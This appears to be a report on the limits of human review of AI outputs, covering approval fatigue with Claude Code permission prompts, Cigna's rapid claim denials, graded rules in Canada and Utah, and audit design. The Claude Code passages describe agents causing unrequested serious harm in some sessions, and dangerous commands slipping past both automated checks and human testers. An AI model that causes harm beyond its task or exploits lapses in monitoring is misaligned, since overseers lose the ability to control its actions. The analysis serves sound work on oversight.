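Skimming looks even worse when the count includes good outputs that reviewers spoil. If reviewers wrongly change 1% of the good outputs they see, skimming adds 38 errors, while reading the riskiest 1,000 outputs adds about nine. If hurried reviewers wrongly change 1.6%, they create as many errors as they find, so the university spends 200 hours on review without reducing the number of errors.

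On these figures, staff can properly review about 1,000 requests. Reviewing all 4,000 at the same pace would take 800 hours, or 160 working days for someone who can concentrate on it for five hours a day. A university could find its own limit by timing experienced staff as they read the documents in closed cases and reach the right answer, then dividing the hours available by the time each case takes. It should not set the review time by dividing the hours available by the number of outputs.

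### Why the catch rate falls

The same reviewer will catch a smaller share of errors when hurried, when errors are rare, or after years of letting the AI do the work.

Employers can pressure reviewers to hurry. Debby Day, a doctor who worked for the American health insurer Cigna for nearly 15 years, reviewed treatment requests after nurses had prepared the files. Rucker and Armstrong (2024) report in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* that she found files with the wrong name, the wrong body part or the wrong disease. In one, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the error, which avoided an almost certain denial. She said her bosses put her on a performance improvement plan and told her to work faster.

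People rather than an AI had made those mistakes, but reviewers would face the same pressure with AI-prepared files. Checking that a file is about the right patient takes time, which looks like slowness on a manager's spreadsheet. The spreadsheet records a better performance for a colleague who approves the same file faster with the error still in it.

Reviewers can miss rare errors even when they have enough time. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. People who rarely find anything tend to give up each search sooner.

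These percentages don't carry over directly to the resit office, because reading a hospital letter is different from looking for a hammer in a picture. But the mechanism plausibly applies there too, since a reviewer who has approved fifty correct drafts in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct. Sending reviewers the riskiest requests might therefore also help by making errors less rare, as 14% of those requests are wrong, compared with 5% overall.

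The effect also means that review gets less productive as the AI improves. Suppose a better AI makes only 40 serious errors in 4,000 requests, and bored reviewers catch 20% of them. They find eight errors in 200 hours, or one every 25 hours. Students are still far better off, because 32 errors remain instead of 140. But the improvement came from the AI, and a university that credits it to the reviewers will overestimate how well they would cope if an update made the AI worse.

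Reviewers can also lose the skill they need to check outputs. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. As a machine does more of the work, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared to take over when the machine fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies the idea to AI and adds that people who learn a task with AI may never acquire the skill.

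Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. Loss of skill is only one possible explanation, because the researchers did not assign the AI at random and the patients may have differed between the two periods. Such a loss would be worrying because these doctors were experienced and the change took only months.

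### Cigna's claim denials

Cigna has become the best-known example of high-volume sign-off. Its PxDx process, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepts for that diagnosis. PxDx is more than a decade old and much simpler than a modern AI system. Cigna (2025) denies in its court papers that PxDx is an "algorithm".

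In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records of how quickly Cigna's doctors dealt with these claims. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 payments, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Three minutes per claim would have taken 15,000 hours.

One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months. Even if she had done nothing else for eight hours every working day, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. A former Cigna doctor described clicking to submit claims in batches: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

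More vigilance would not have helped much, because former employees said the doctors did not see patients' records when they signed, so they had nothing to check the denials against. Alan Muney, who led the team that built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more doctors. Handling a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests themselves.

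Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and any mistakes among the other 285,000 would stand. Nobody outside the company knows how many of the denials were wrong, and some may well have been correct under the patients' policies.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had designed the process to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further.

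Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023 and asked to represent others whose claims it had denied, and their complaint repeats the figure of 1.2 seconds. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let some of them go ahead with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to them and competed unfairly. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), Cigna's own terms required a doctor to evaluate whether care was necessary, and the judge did not accept that a doctor does this just by pushing a button.

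Three of the six plaintiffs could not pursue those claims because the court found, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), that PxDx had not handled their cases. Cigna had provided a statement from one of its medical officers saying so, and the plaintiffs had no evidence against it. It is hard for patients to prove how an insurer reviewed their insurance claims, since the insurer holds the records.

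The case was still at the evidence-gathering stage in August 2026, with two named plaintiffs left. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed that the plaintiffs ask in October to represent a whole class of patients, with written arguments on that request continuing until March 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut. The March 2025 ruling decided only whether the claims could proceed, not whether Cigna's doctors had reviewed patients' cases too quickly.

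### Approving an AI agent's actions

AI agents multiply the number of approvals people have to give. An agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, running commands and sending messages. Developers often make it ask for permission before each step that could do damage.

Suppose the university replaces its drafting AI with an agent that opens each letter, looks up the exam date, checks the rules, writes a decision, updates the student's record and sends the email. If a person has to approve all six steps, 4,000 requests produce 24,000 approvals, and the 200 hours now allow 30 seconds for each. Most of the steps would also look fine one at a time, even if the agent had misread the letter and was about to refuse a student who should have a new sitting.

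Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. They may reject a plan simply because they want something different, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch mistakes. It does suggest that people engage more with a plan than with one of dozens of commands in a day.

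Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on coding tasks with the agent. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

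Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as *approval fatigue*, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". The experiment measures it unusually directly, but the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a deleted file. The testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was announcing that an automated check would replace most of these approvals by default.

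Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either switched off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A university that makes staff approve 24,000 steps should expect them to look for similar ways to skip the approvals.

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, concludes that as agents take on longer and more complex tasks, it "becomes impossible for humans to approve each action". It recommends asking for human decisions at points chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. The AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity have both told the US government that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability. Microsoft has argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person.

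The Singapore Consensus also cites evidence that experienced users let more actions through automatically but interrupt the agent more often. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions at once without approving each action, but he still reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code himself. That seems a sensible use of limited attention for someone who knows the work well, but a beginner might not know when to interrupt.

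Bengio and colleagues would relax the approval requirements for agents that prove reliable, but reliability is hard to establish. If tired reviewers approved 97% of an agent's actions, their approvals are weak evidence that 97% were right.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* explains why approving an agent's actions is so tiring. The person approving them is usually also trying to do their own work. They have to remember the agent's plan and past actions, and imagine what the next step might lead to, while the agent produces material faster than anyone can read. Overseeing a group of agents is even more demanding. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, mention oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" as one way such systems can fail.

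The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and the person examines all of it together. For a resit request, the reviewer would check the letter, the rules and the proposed decision before the agent updates the record or sends anything. This would take one three-minute review instead of six 30-second interruptions. The paper also recommends enforced breaks, shifts, and switching people between tasks. These proposals are reasonable, but the paper does not test them on people supervising agents, and breaks do not add to the time available for review.

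### Hiring more reviewers

In the example with 4,000 requests, the university could pay for 600 more hours of staff time, which would give every request twelve minutes. If the catch rate stayed at 80%, staff would find 48 of the 60 errors in the requests that nobody had opened. Each would take 12.5 hours of staff time to find, compared with 1.8 hours for each of the 112 errors in the riskiest pile.

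That is a lot of staff time, but it could be reasonable if the alternative is that a student wrongly loses an exam. The university should compare it with the time staff would need without the AI. If experienced staff take 15 minutes to decide a request themselves, all 4,000 would take 1,000 hours, so full review of the AI's drafts saves only a fifth of the work. Full review also needs many more people who can recognise a wrong decision, and some of them will be new.

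Another option is to have two people review each output. If each spends three minutes on every request and catches 30% of the errors, together they will catch 51%, provided their mistakes are independent. They would find 102 errors in 400 hours of combined work, fewer than one person finds in 200 hours by reading the riskiest requests carefully. In practice their mistakes would overlap, because both would be in a hurry and looking at the same screen. Each might also relax because someone else was checking.

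A second reviewer from within the same system may add little, as one Cigna patient's case illustrates. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a different Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the purpose of the test was to find out whether he had one. Seven months after the test, a reviewer from outside the company read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

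### Using AI to help the reviewer

AI can help more than extra staff because its performance does not necessarily fall over a long session. In the experiment, Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, regardless of how long the session had lasted.

AI assistance can raise the number of outputs that people can oversee. Suppose the university has another AI check all 4,000 drafts. It flags 160 of the 200 errors and wrongly flags 5% of the good drafts, another 190. Staff spend twelve minutes on each of the 350 flagged requests, which takes 70 hours, and catch 80% of the flagged errors, or 128. When they read the riskiest 1,000 drafts instead, they found 112 errors and took about three times as long.

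Now suppose that half of the 200 errors come from misreading discharge letters, and that the checking AI misreads them in the same way. It flags 80 of the other 100 errors, and staff confirm 64, only four more than the university found by skimming. The 100 students whose letters were misread are worse off than before, because no staff member looks at their requests.

Two AIs are likely to share an error if they are versions of the same model or were trained on similar data. They will also share an error if the university gives both the same out-of-date rule, or if the checking AI reads the first AI's summary instead of the letter. Buying the checking AI from a different company may help with faults in the model, though models from three companies shared some faults in OpRaise's marking study. It doesn't help with information that neither AI can find, such as the email from the student's mother.

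People and AI can miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check missed 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those, so 110 got past both. At their overall catch rate, the testers would have caught about 16. The commands that got past the check were apparently harder for people as well. A university that puts a person behind an AI check should therefore expect more errors to get past both than multiplying their separate miss rates would predict.

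Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. This supports the experiment's result but is weaker evidence, because an AI graded the harm and users who choose manual approval may do different work.

The checking AI costs little to run compared with the staff time spent on false alarms and on testing the checker. In the example, staff spend 38 of their 70 hours on good drafts that the AI flagged by mistake. Somebody also has to test the AI, and test it again when the supplier updates it. Bengio and colleagues warn that people may struggle to understand and verify oversight when developers hand it over to AI. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to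 live systems.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* partly accepts that better tools will help, but points out that they can't make up for a shift that is too long. Staff may also come to assume that any draft without a flag is right.

The university can guard against this with some of the time it saves. In the case where both AIs misread discharge letters, staff need only 54 hours for the flagged requests, which leaves 146 hours. That is enough time to spend twelve minutes on each of 730 randomly chosen unflagged requests. About 20 of them would contain a misread letter, and at an 80% catch rate staff would find 16. Finding the same mistake 16 times would give the university reason to recheck every request with a hospital letter.

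## Which outputs need a person's approval, and what can protect the rest?

If staff can properly review only about a quarter of an AI's outputs, the university has to choose which ones a person must approve. EDPS (2026) advises institutions to match oversight to the risk that a system poses, with lighter checks where the risk is lower. For a single output, the need for approval depends mainly on five questions:

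- How badly would a mistake hurt the person? A student sent to the wrong seminar room loses an hour, while a student wrongly expelled may lose a career.
- Can the university undo the mistake in time? It can reverse a refused extension the same afternoon, but it can't give an applicant a place on a course that has filled up.
- Does the case call for discretion or a hearing? Nobody needs a hearing about the date of a deadline, but a student accused of cheating does.
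- Can the university predict where the AI will go wrong? If nearly all the errors involve hospital letters, staff can read those requests and leave the others. If wrong outputs look just like right ones, staff can't tell which to read.
- Will the person notice the mistake, and can they do anything about it? A student who gets a 58 usually can't tell that the essay deserved a 64.

The answers for six university outputs might look like this. The table leaves out the predictability of errors, which depends on the particular AI.

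| Output | Harm if wrong | Can the university undo it? | Discretion or hearing? | Would the person notice? | Who should approve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply about a seminar room | A missed class | Little to undo | No | Yes | Nobody |
| Three-day coursework extension | Slight | Yes | Rarely | Yes, if refused | Staff, for refusals only |
| New exam sitting after illness | A failed course, if refused | For a few weeks | Sometimes | Often | Staff, for refusals and unclear cases |
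| Final essay mark | A lower mark or degree | With difficulty after graduation | Academic judgement | Rarely | A lecturer who has read the essay |
| Rejection of an applicant | A lost place | Seldom | Yes | Almost never | Staff who have read the application |
| Expulsion | Loss of the degree | Only in part | A hearing | Yes | A panel, after the hearing |

Either the severity of a mistake or the difficulty of catching it can be enough to require a person's approval. A student who is expelled will notice and has every reason to appeal, but the university still owes her a hearing before expelling her. A rejected applicant loses less, but a wrong rejection is harder to catch because a popular course turns most people away and a mistaken refusal looks like all the others.

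Small details can move an output up the table. If the AI answers a timetable question with the wrong day for a student's exam, she could miss it and fail the course. The university can guard against this without an approver by having the software copy the date from the official timetable.

For extensions and resits, whether a person needs to approve a decision depends as much on the outcome as on the type of request. If the AI grants 2,800 of 4,000 requests by itself, staff with 200 hours can spend ten minutes on each of the other 1,200. This works where a wrong approval does little harm. It would not work for scholarships, because money given to the wrong student is no longer available for the right one. Students may also learn what kind of letter the AI accepts, so staff would still need to check some of the approvals.

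### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government has had graded rules since 2019. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to government departments and divides systems into four levels. In the 2023 text, these were the main differences:

| Level | Typical impact | Human role | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system may decide without direct human involvement | None |
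| II | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | The system may decide without direct human involvement | None |
| III | High, ongoing and hard to reverse | People intervene at set points, and a person makes the final decision | The department's deputy head |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and permanent | People intervene at set points, and a person makes the final decision | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

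The Canadian government amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The directive also covers systems that only assist an official, according to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A department therefore can't avoid the rules by having an official sign off on the system's output, as an institution might try to do under Article 22 of the GDPR.

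The levels are sensible, but the way departments calculate them is less convincing. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The department converts its total to a percentage, and Level III begins at 51%. Questions about the system's impact, including whether people can reverse the decision, account for only 52 points, and the type of decision for another 8. A system that scored the maximum on both and nothing elsewhere would get 60 points, or 36%, which would put it at Level II, where no person has to be involved.

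A result this extreme is unlikely, because real systems would also score points for other things, such as using personal data, but smaller versions of the problem are easy to imagine. A department that scores at least 80% on a second set of questions, about consultation and safeguards, gets 15% off its risk score. This would lower a 58% score to about 49%, and the department would no longer need a person to make the final decision. Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, which seems the wrong way round, since not knowing how a system works is itself a risk.

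A university could use the same four levels but base the level on the worst answer instead of a total score. It should also assign levels to individual outcomes as well as whole systems, so that it can treat refusing a resit differently from granting one.

### The Utah prescribing pilots

Canada's directive fixes the human role according to impact, while Utah reduces it as evidence about the AI builds up. In October 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported that the state had approved an AI from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne. Patients need no office visit, and prices start at $4.99 a month.

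ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year pilot with three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician is in the loop and approves every prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, which runs to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician on the loop reviews them afterwards, every day. In the third, physicians audit the system by reviewing a sample of prescriptions each week.

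The state's general account of such pilots, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, differs slightly. It describes approval by two independent physicians in the first stage, weekly reviews in the second, and monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions in the third. To leave the first stage, a company must show at least 95% agreement between the AI and physicians. The AI must also not have missed any "hard stops", which are cases it has to block or pass to a doctor, such as a pregnant patient or someone with severe acne.

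A company that misses a benchmark does not advance, but the benchmarks may be easier to meet than they look. Suppose 30 of 300 patients should trigger a hard stop. An AI that misses one such patient in 20, on average, would still have about a one in five chance of catching all 30. Anchoring may also inflate the agreement rate if physicians see the AI's recommendation before they form their own view. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, but this does not establish how many of the recommendations were right.

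Utah has tightened a threshold in an earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The AI could originally leave the first stage after 250 prescriptions in total, but now needs 250 in each group of medicines. A university should copy this rule, because correctly handling 250 requests with hospital letters doesn't show that an AI can be trusted to decide requests from bereaved students.

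The earlier pilot also met resistance in April 2026, when 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending its immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that the state refused because physicians were still checking every renewal. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

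That description is accurate, but the arrangement may be acceptable for acne cream. The AI can't prescribe tablets, patients can see whether their skin is improving, and they can ask for a free consultation with a physician at any time. The state also says it is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do great harm or be hard to undo. A wrongful expulsion would do both, however many other cases the AI had got right.

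### Safeguards for outputs that nobody approves

Limits on what the AI may do are probably the most dependable safeguard, because they don't rely on anyone noticing a mistake. Nolla's AI can choose only from a list of treatments that physicians have approved in advance. A university could let its AI grant extensions of up to 72 hours but give it no way to refuse one, change a mark or remove a student from a course. The AI can still choose wrongly within its limits, and it can misread the facts that determine whether a limit applies. For example, a rule that a person must handle every request involving a disability won't help a student whose disability the AI has overlooked.

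Testing before use finds faults in the kinds of case the university already has on file. If the local hospital redesigns its discharge letter in January, a trial on last year's requests will not have covered the new version. A supplier's update can also make an old test worthless. The people who find a fault also need the power to act on it. In 2020 Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school exam grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS points out that Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how Ofqual used the algorithm.

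Routing means that the AI decides ordinary cases and passes uncertain ones to a person. Gaube and colleagues call this "handover", and rank it as less demanding than having people spot the AI's errors. But the AI has to recognise when a case is beyond its abilities. The EDPS warns that systems often can't judge their own limits, and that even an uncertain system may carry on if nobody has designed it to stop. Its example is Babylon Health's symptom checker, which sometimes failed to recognise serious conditions such as heart attacks.

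The AI in the resit case had the same problem, since its firm refusal gave no sign of uncertainty. The university should therefore also send staff every request that mentions a hospital, a death or a disability, however confident the AI is. Managers must not treat a high number of these referrals as a failure. Utah writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer patients.

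In a random audit, staff examine a sample of outputs in full, including those the AI produced with high confidence. If a fault affects one decision in 20, a sample of 100 will almost certainly contain an example. If it affects one in 200, a sample of that size will contain none about 60% of the time. An audit helps the affected students only if staff reopen their cases and look for similar errors outside the sample.

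Notice and appeal can catch mistakes that all these checks miss, because the student may know something that no test or audit could find, such as that her mother emailed the office. The ICO tells institutions to explain how to challenge a solely automated decision when they deliver it. But an appeal depends on the student realising that something is wrong, so it is a poor safeguard for rejected applicants.

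Finally, the university needs to be able to withdraw the AI. In Utah's pilots, a serious failure pauses the AI's autonomy and returns every case to physicians. A university that no longer has the staff who used to decide these requests can't do the same, so its managers will be tempted to keep a faulty system running. Withdrawal also requires somebody to notice the fault. In 2020, hundreds of thousands of students received Ofqual's A-level grades at once and could compare them with their teachers' predictions, and Ofqual abandoned the grades four days later. When an AI wrongly refuses students one at a time, they have no similar comparison to make.

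### Proving the oversight first

Ben Green thinks institutions should have to justify relying on human oversight before they start. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies and found that they require people to do things they mostly can't, such as reliably spotting an algorithm's mistakes. He argues that the policies then make matters worse by making faulty tools seem safe. An institution can answer critics of a tool's errors by saying that a person checks everything, and if the tool does harm, the institution and the supplier can blame that person.

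Green's argument depends on what the institution would have done without the promise of oversight. If a university would have rejected the resit AI as too unreliable to use alone, the promise of human review led it to adopt a bad tool, and students are worse off. If it would have bought the AI anyway, a weak reviewer at least catches a few mistakes. Green's argument is more persuasive in the first case, which is probably common because "a person makes the final decision" is one of the easiest assurances to give a doubtful committee.

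He proposes a two-stage process. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review that case, and the agency could not use the algorithm without democratic approval. For the resit AI, the university would have to show that its reviewers catch wrong refusals at the speed they will actually work, not just state that they have been trained.

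Utah's pilots meet part of this standard, because the state publishes its agreements and requires companies to meet set benchmarks. But officials approve the pilots, and the medical board only advises. Universities have no voting public, so the nearest equivalent might be a senate that includes elected staff and students.

The main objection to Green's proposal is that the existing process has never had to pass such a test. If tired staff wrongly refuse 8% of resit requests and an AI would wrongly refuse 3%, spending two years arguing about evidence will leave more students wrongly refused in the meantime. The university should therefore measure both error rates, which would make the test fairer and might also show how poor the old decisions were.

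Johann Laux's 2024 article *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* starts from a similar worry that overseers may lack the competence for the job or have incentives to do it badly. He borrows his answer from democratic government, which limits officials' powers, gives them fixed terms and lets courts review what they do, rather than relying on them to be wise or honest. Laux wants institutions to plan for failing overseers in the same way, with principles that include giving reasons, deciding collectively and being open about how oversight works.

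In a university, this might mean that the office that saves money by using the AI does not also audit it, that auditors are replaced every two years, and that students can read the audit reports. Such arrangements would help prevent oversight that worked in the initial trial from deteriorating once everyone stops paying attention, a problem that Green's proposal leaves open. They also take time, so a small department might do better with one independent auditor who has the power to stop the system than with three committees.

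### The claim to a human decision

People may be owed a human decision even if an AI's would be more accurate, so preventing errors may not be the only reason to require a person's approval. Suppose five of every 100 students whom misconduct panels expel are innocent, and an AI would reduce this to two. An accused student could still reasonably want the panel to decide.

She wants to put her case to someone who might be persuaded and who understands what losing a degree would mean. The panel might decide that the usual penalty is wrong for a situation the people who wrote the rules never imagined. If it expels her anyway, its members have to tell her why and live with the decision. An AI can also write reasons, perhaps better ones than most panels, but nobody can hold it accountable for them. If the reasons turn out to be false, it can't resign, and it would lose nothing by apologizing.

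In their 2019 article *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue on grounds of equality that in a democracy, those who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. A lecturer on a misconduct panel could one day face a panel, but an AI never will, so making it more accurate would not remove this objection.

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticises research on oversight for concentrating on the professional who uses the AI. Ji's central question is whether the person affected "retains room to understand, question, and reshape" the decision. A reviewer could study the person's file carefully for an hour and still leave them no such room, for instance by not asking them anything.

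This is a strong case, but in the example, keeping the decision human means that three more of every 100 expelled students are innocent and lose their degrees despite having been heard. Whether that is acceptable depends on what is being decided. The claim to a human decision is strongest where someone has to judge blame or choose a penalty, and weakest where the question is purely factual, such as whether a form arrived before midnight. Many people would also give up that claim for a medical diagnosis, as did the workshop participants who put accuracy first for strokes. For expulsions, the university could keep the panel and have it reconsider whenever an AI finds a factual mistake in a draft decision. That would preserve the hearing and might prevent some of the three additional wrongful expulsions.

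Hurried sign-off provides almost none of what the accused student wants. At most, it gives her the name of someone to hold responsible. In Utah's pilots, every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, even in the later stages, when no physician has seen the case before the prescription goes out. Patients benefit from having someone to hold responsible, but nobody has considered their situation. Sign-off can even be worse than an openly automated decision, because a student who believes that a person has read her letter has less reason to ask for one to do so.

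Appeals can provide a real hearing, but only to people who use them. Suppose an AI wrongly refuses 100 students, ten of them appeal, and staff overturn eight of the refusals. The other 92 students remain wrongly refused. The 10% appeal rate in this example is higher than the 5% that Cigna expected among its patients. The students who don't appeal are also unlikely to be a random group, because someone who is ill or new to the country may find it harder to write an appeal than someone with a confident parent.

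A right to appeal can be valuable even to students who don't use it, just as many students are glad to have office hours they never visit. But this is true only if they know about the appeal, can make it in time and don't fear that it will count against them. *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (Government of Canada, 2024) proposed that ways of challenging a decision should be "timely, effective, and easy to access". A button in the refusal email labelled "ask a person to look at this", with no form and no need to give grounds, would come close to meeting those requirements. If it led 60 of the 100 students to appeal, staff working at the same standard would correct 48 refusals instead of eight.

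Even an easy appeal starts from the existing rules. Ji points out that people can usually challenge a decision only after someone else has fixed what counts as success. The resit student can argue in her appeal that her letter covers Tuesday, but not that the university should trust students about short illnesses and stop asking for letters. She would have to make that second argument to whoever approves the rules and the AI, which is a reason to include students in the public review that Green proposes.

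For refusals that matter, the university could offer the hearing before the decision takes effect. It would tell the student that it is inclined to refuse, give the reasons, and promise that a person will read her reply. Staff should then phone a sample of the students who don't answer. If several of them were too ill to write, the university should stop treating silence as acceptance.

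## How can an institution tell whether its reviews work?

If the student who was refused a new sitting asks who looked at her request, the university can check its log, which records a staff member's name, the word "approved" and a time. This proves only that somebody using that account clicked a button. It doesn't show whether the staff member opened the hospital letter, or what he would have decided without the AI. To judge the review, someone else has to be able to reconstruct it.

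Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, a framework for checking AI agents in drug development, list what this takes on the AI's side: its inputs, the sources it retrieved, the tools it used, its outputs, the software versions and a trace of its decisions. An auditor should also be able to tell what evidence was available at the time. With the reviewer's part added, the record of a resit request would hold:

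- the request and every document on file at the moment of review
- the AI's full output, with the version of the model and its instructions
- the rules and documents that the AI consulted
- what the reviewer could see, what they opened and when
- the reviewer's first view, saved before the AI's output appeared
- the final decision, the reasons for it and any facts the reviewer added

The state of the file at the time of review matters because the file can change afterwards. If a reviewer decides carefully on Friday, the hospital sends a clearer letter on Monday, and the system keeps only the latest version, the reviewer will look careless. It also matters which sources the AI used, because the reviewer may have had no way to spot a gap in them. The AI's draft can look sound even if the AI never retrieved the rule that allows late requests after a hospital stay.

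*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies also log defects in AI-generated work, their severity, and whether they came to light during review or later. A university could do the same for wrong decisions, because even a thorough record of each review won't show which reviews failed.

### Override rates and review times

The easiest measure to collect is the override rate, the share of the AI's outputs that reviewers change. It limits the catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that reviewers correct. If the AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 requests (5%) and reviewers change 20 outputs (2%), they have caught at most 20 of the 50 errors, or 40%. If five of those 20 outputs were already correct, reviewers caught only 15 errors, or 30%.

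An institution has to measure the AI's error rate independently of the reviews. A manager who sees that reviewers change 2% of outputs and concludes that the AI is right 98% of the time has assumed that the reviewers miss nothing. Without an independent error rate, the manager can't tell whether reviewers change so few outputs because the AI is accurate or because they barely check its work.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. This is right over many requests but can be unfair to a reviewer who has seen only a few. If the machine has a 5% error rate, a reviewer has a 36% chance of having seen no errors after 20 requests. After 100 requests, the chance is below 1%.

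A high override rate isn't necessarily good either. Gaube and colleagues point out that effective oversight has to reduce the risks from human intervention as well as from the AI, so a university should also count mistaken overrides.

If reviewers save their first view before seeing the AI's recommendation, the institution can measure how often they switch to agree with it. For example, if first views differ from the AI's recommendation in 6% of requests but final decisions differ in only 2%, reviewers gave way in about two-thirds of their disagreements. A colleague can read those cases and check whether the AI's recommendation was well supported.

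The software can also time each review. If half of all requests with a medical letter take less than 20 seconds, many reviewers are not reading the letter. Times that barely vary are suspicious too, because a two-line request and a ten-page medical history shouldn't both take 90 seconds.

The time spent on a review can show that it was bad, but not that it was good. A reviewer may leave a file open without reading it, and a faster review is not always worse. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes a four-month field study of airport staff who checked bags on screen for up to an hour at a time. They got faster as the session went on, but the share of threats they caught fell only when they had many images to check per minute.

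Reviewers' confidence is no better as a measure. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people who used a new screen to check an AI agent's work found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

### Second reviews and appeals

In a blind second review, a colleague decides the request again from the original documents, without seeing the AI's output or the first decision. If the two decisions differ, a third person decides, because the second reviewer can be wrong too. The university should pick the cases at random after the first review, so nobody knows in advance which ones a colleague will check.

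This finds the AI's real errors, including kinds nobody thought to look for, as well as correct outputs that the first reviewer changed to wrong ones. It also provides the independent error rate required for the override calculation. It works less well for essay marks, where two lecturers can reasonably differ by several points.

The drawback is the time this takes. At twelve minutes each, reviewing 200 requests again takes 40 hours. With a 5% error rate, the sample would contain about ten AI errors. If the first reviewers caught four of them, their measured catch rate would be 40%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 69%. Collecting 60 AI errors would mean reviewing 1,200 requests again, which would take 240 hours. In the earlier example, staff had 200 hours for all the original reviews.

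Appeals take less staff time because students find the mistakes, but they undercount errors. Some students don't notice the mistake or are too ill to write, and nobody appeals against a sitting that the university granted by mistake. The count also depends on how easy it is to appeal. In the earlier example, a button labelled "ask a person to look at this" raised the number of corrected refusals from eight to 48, although the original reviews were no worse. If a university blames its managers for every overturned refusal, they have a reason to hide the button.

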